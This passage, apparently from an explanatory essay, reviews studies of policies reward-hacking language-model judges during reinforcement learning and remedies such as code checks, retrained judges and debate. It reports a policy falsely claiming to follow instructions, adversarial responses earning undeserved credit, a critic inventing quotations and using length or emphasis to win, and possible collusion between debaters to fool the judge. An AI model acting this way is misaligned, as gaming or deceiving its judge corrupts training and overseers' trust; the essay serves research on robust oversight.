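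ReVeR, using models of 4 billion parameters, was more accurate on average than rubric judges twice its size that compare answers in pairs. It also produced better policies overall when used for training, with the clearest gains in following instructions. The policy trained with the most accurate pairwise judge claimed to have followed its instructions, which can sway a judge that only reads the answer but doesn't affect a word count. On a test of whether it had followed them, this policy did worse than before training.

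*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model only copies the relevant value from the response, and code compares it with the correct one. The model is given neither the correct value nor the image, because it might otherwise fill in an answer that the response never gave.

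They tested this on ordinary responses and on responses constructed to earn credit they didn't deserve:

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks, correct values and image hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values and image visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

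The three set-ups look almost the same on ordinary responses and differ clearly only on the constructed ones. Showing the judge more information made it easier to fool, which complicates the requirement that an overseer see what it needs to judge a step. It may be safer to show the judge what the agent knew and did but hide the answer the agent was supposed to reach.

The code checks reduced undeserved credit on adversarial responses by only about 3 points, and nearly a fifth of that credit remained. The code compares values exactly, but a response can still mislead the language model that copies out the value. Yu and colleagues wrote the adversarial responses in advance, whereas a policy in training would keep searching for new ones. Encouragingly, their policies trained for 1,000 steps and usually kept their gains for longer than policies rewarded only for correct final answers.

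Tools strengthen the overseer in the sense Christiano's design requires, because they let the judge check claims it previously had to take on trust. For a coding agent, the judge could run the program after an edit, as ADAPRA's reviewer does. Tools help only with what they can check. The judge must still rely on reading to assess whether a search was sensible or an explanation honest, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from false word counts can still gain reward by misleading the judge on those points.

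### Stronger and updated judges

Developers can also improve the judge. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges that wrote about 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 980 tokens before giving a score. Policies hacked the judge with the shortest reasoning soonest, and policies trained against judges that reasoned longer got higher scores from the gold judge. But the policies trained against the judge with the longest reasoning had hacked the gold judge too, so part of the apparent robustness was a hack that worked on more judges.

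Another approach is to retrain the judge whenever it fails. For the repeated letters, a developer would add examples to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy told Patel that the resulting judge would have new weaknesses, because the supply of inputs that fool such a large model is endless. He thought these weaknesses would probably become harder to find after several rounds of retraining, but he wasn't certain.

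Retraining the judge also depends on someone noticing the exploit, because the judge learns only from failures that people or a trustworthy check have labelled. Meanwhile, the policy can keep collecting new scores from the judge. Automatic comparison with the gold judge would not have flagged the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' study. Moonshot updates Kimi K2's critic using checkable tasks, which supply reliable labels, but only for those tasks. Present evidence suggests that larger and updated judges mainly delay exploitation, which can still be useful if training ends first.

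### Debate

To fix this, the DeepMind researchers added an opposing critic. After the policy writes a solution, a second copy of the same network writes a critique, and the judge reads both before voting. If the solution gets 75% of the votes, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. One network learns both roles, but only the solver is needed after training.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
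|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain at the peak was only 2.1 points, but accuracy then stayed near that peak instead of falling. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

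Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent half of each batch training the critic. An experiment with a deliberately weakened judge is better evidence that debate itself helps. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer with a critique than without one, and for longer still when the solver could also reply. With both the critique and the reply, training against the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with a critique alone.

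The critic learned to hack the judge as well. With no word limit, it won almost every debate through sheer length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The critic still relied on bold type and emphatic language, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the reward to attack those too.

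In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver learns to be correct. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues the strongest case regardless of the facts. They admit that the word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, so the judge might miss it. In a separate experiment, a critic trained with the true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

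Of these remedies, debate comes closest to Christiano's suggestion of scaling the overseer and the agent together, because the critic improves along with the policy. This seems essential, since critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic in preliminary tests. But the judge that makes the final decision stays the same, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will eventually exploit any fixed source of reward unless something in the training counteracts it. The debate runs show that a critic can counteract this exploitation for one kind of mathematics problem, with a word limit the researchers found by trial and error. The experiment didn't test debating every step of an agent's work, which would need many more critiques.

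Debate also works only if both sides try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so developers would have to start debate training before models become misaligned.
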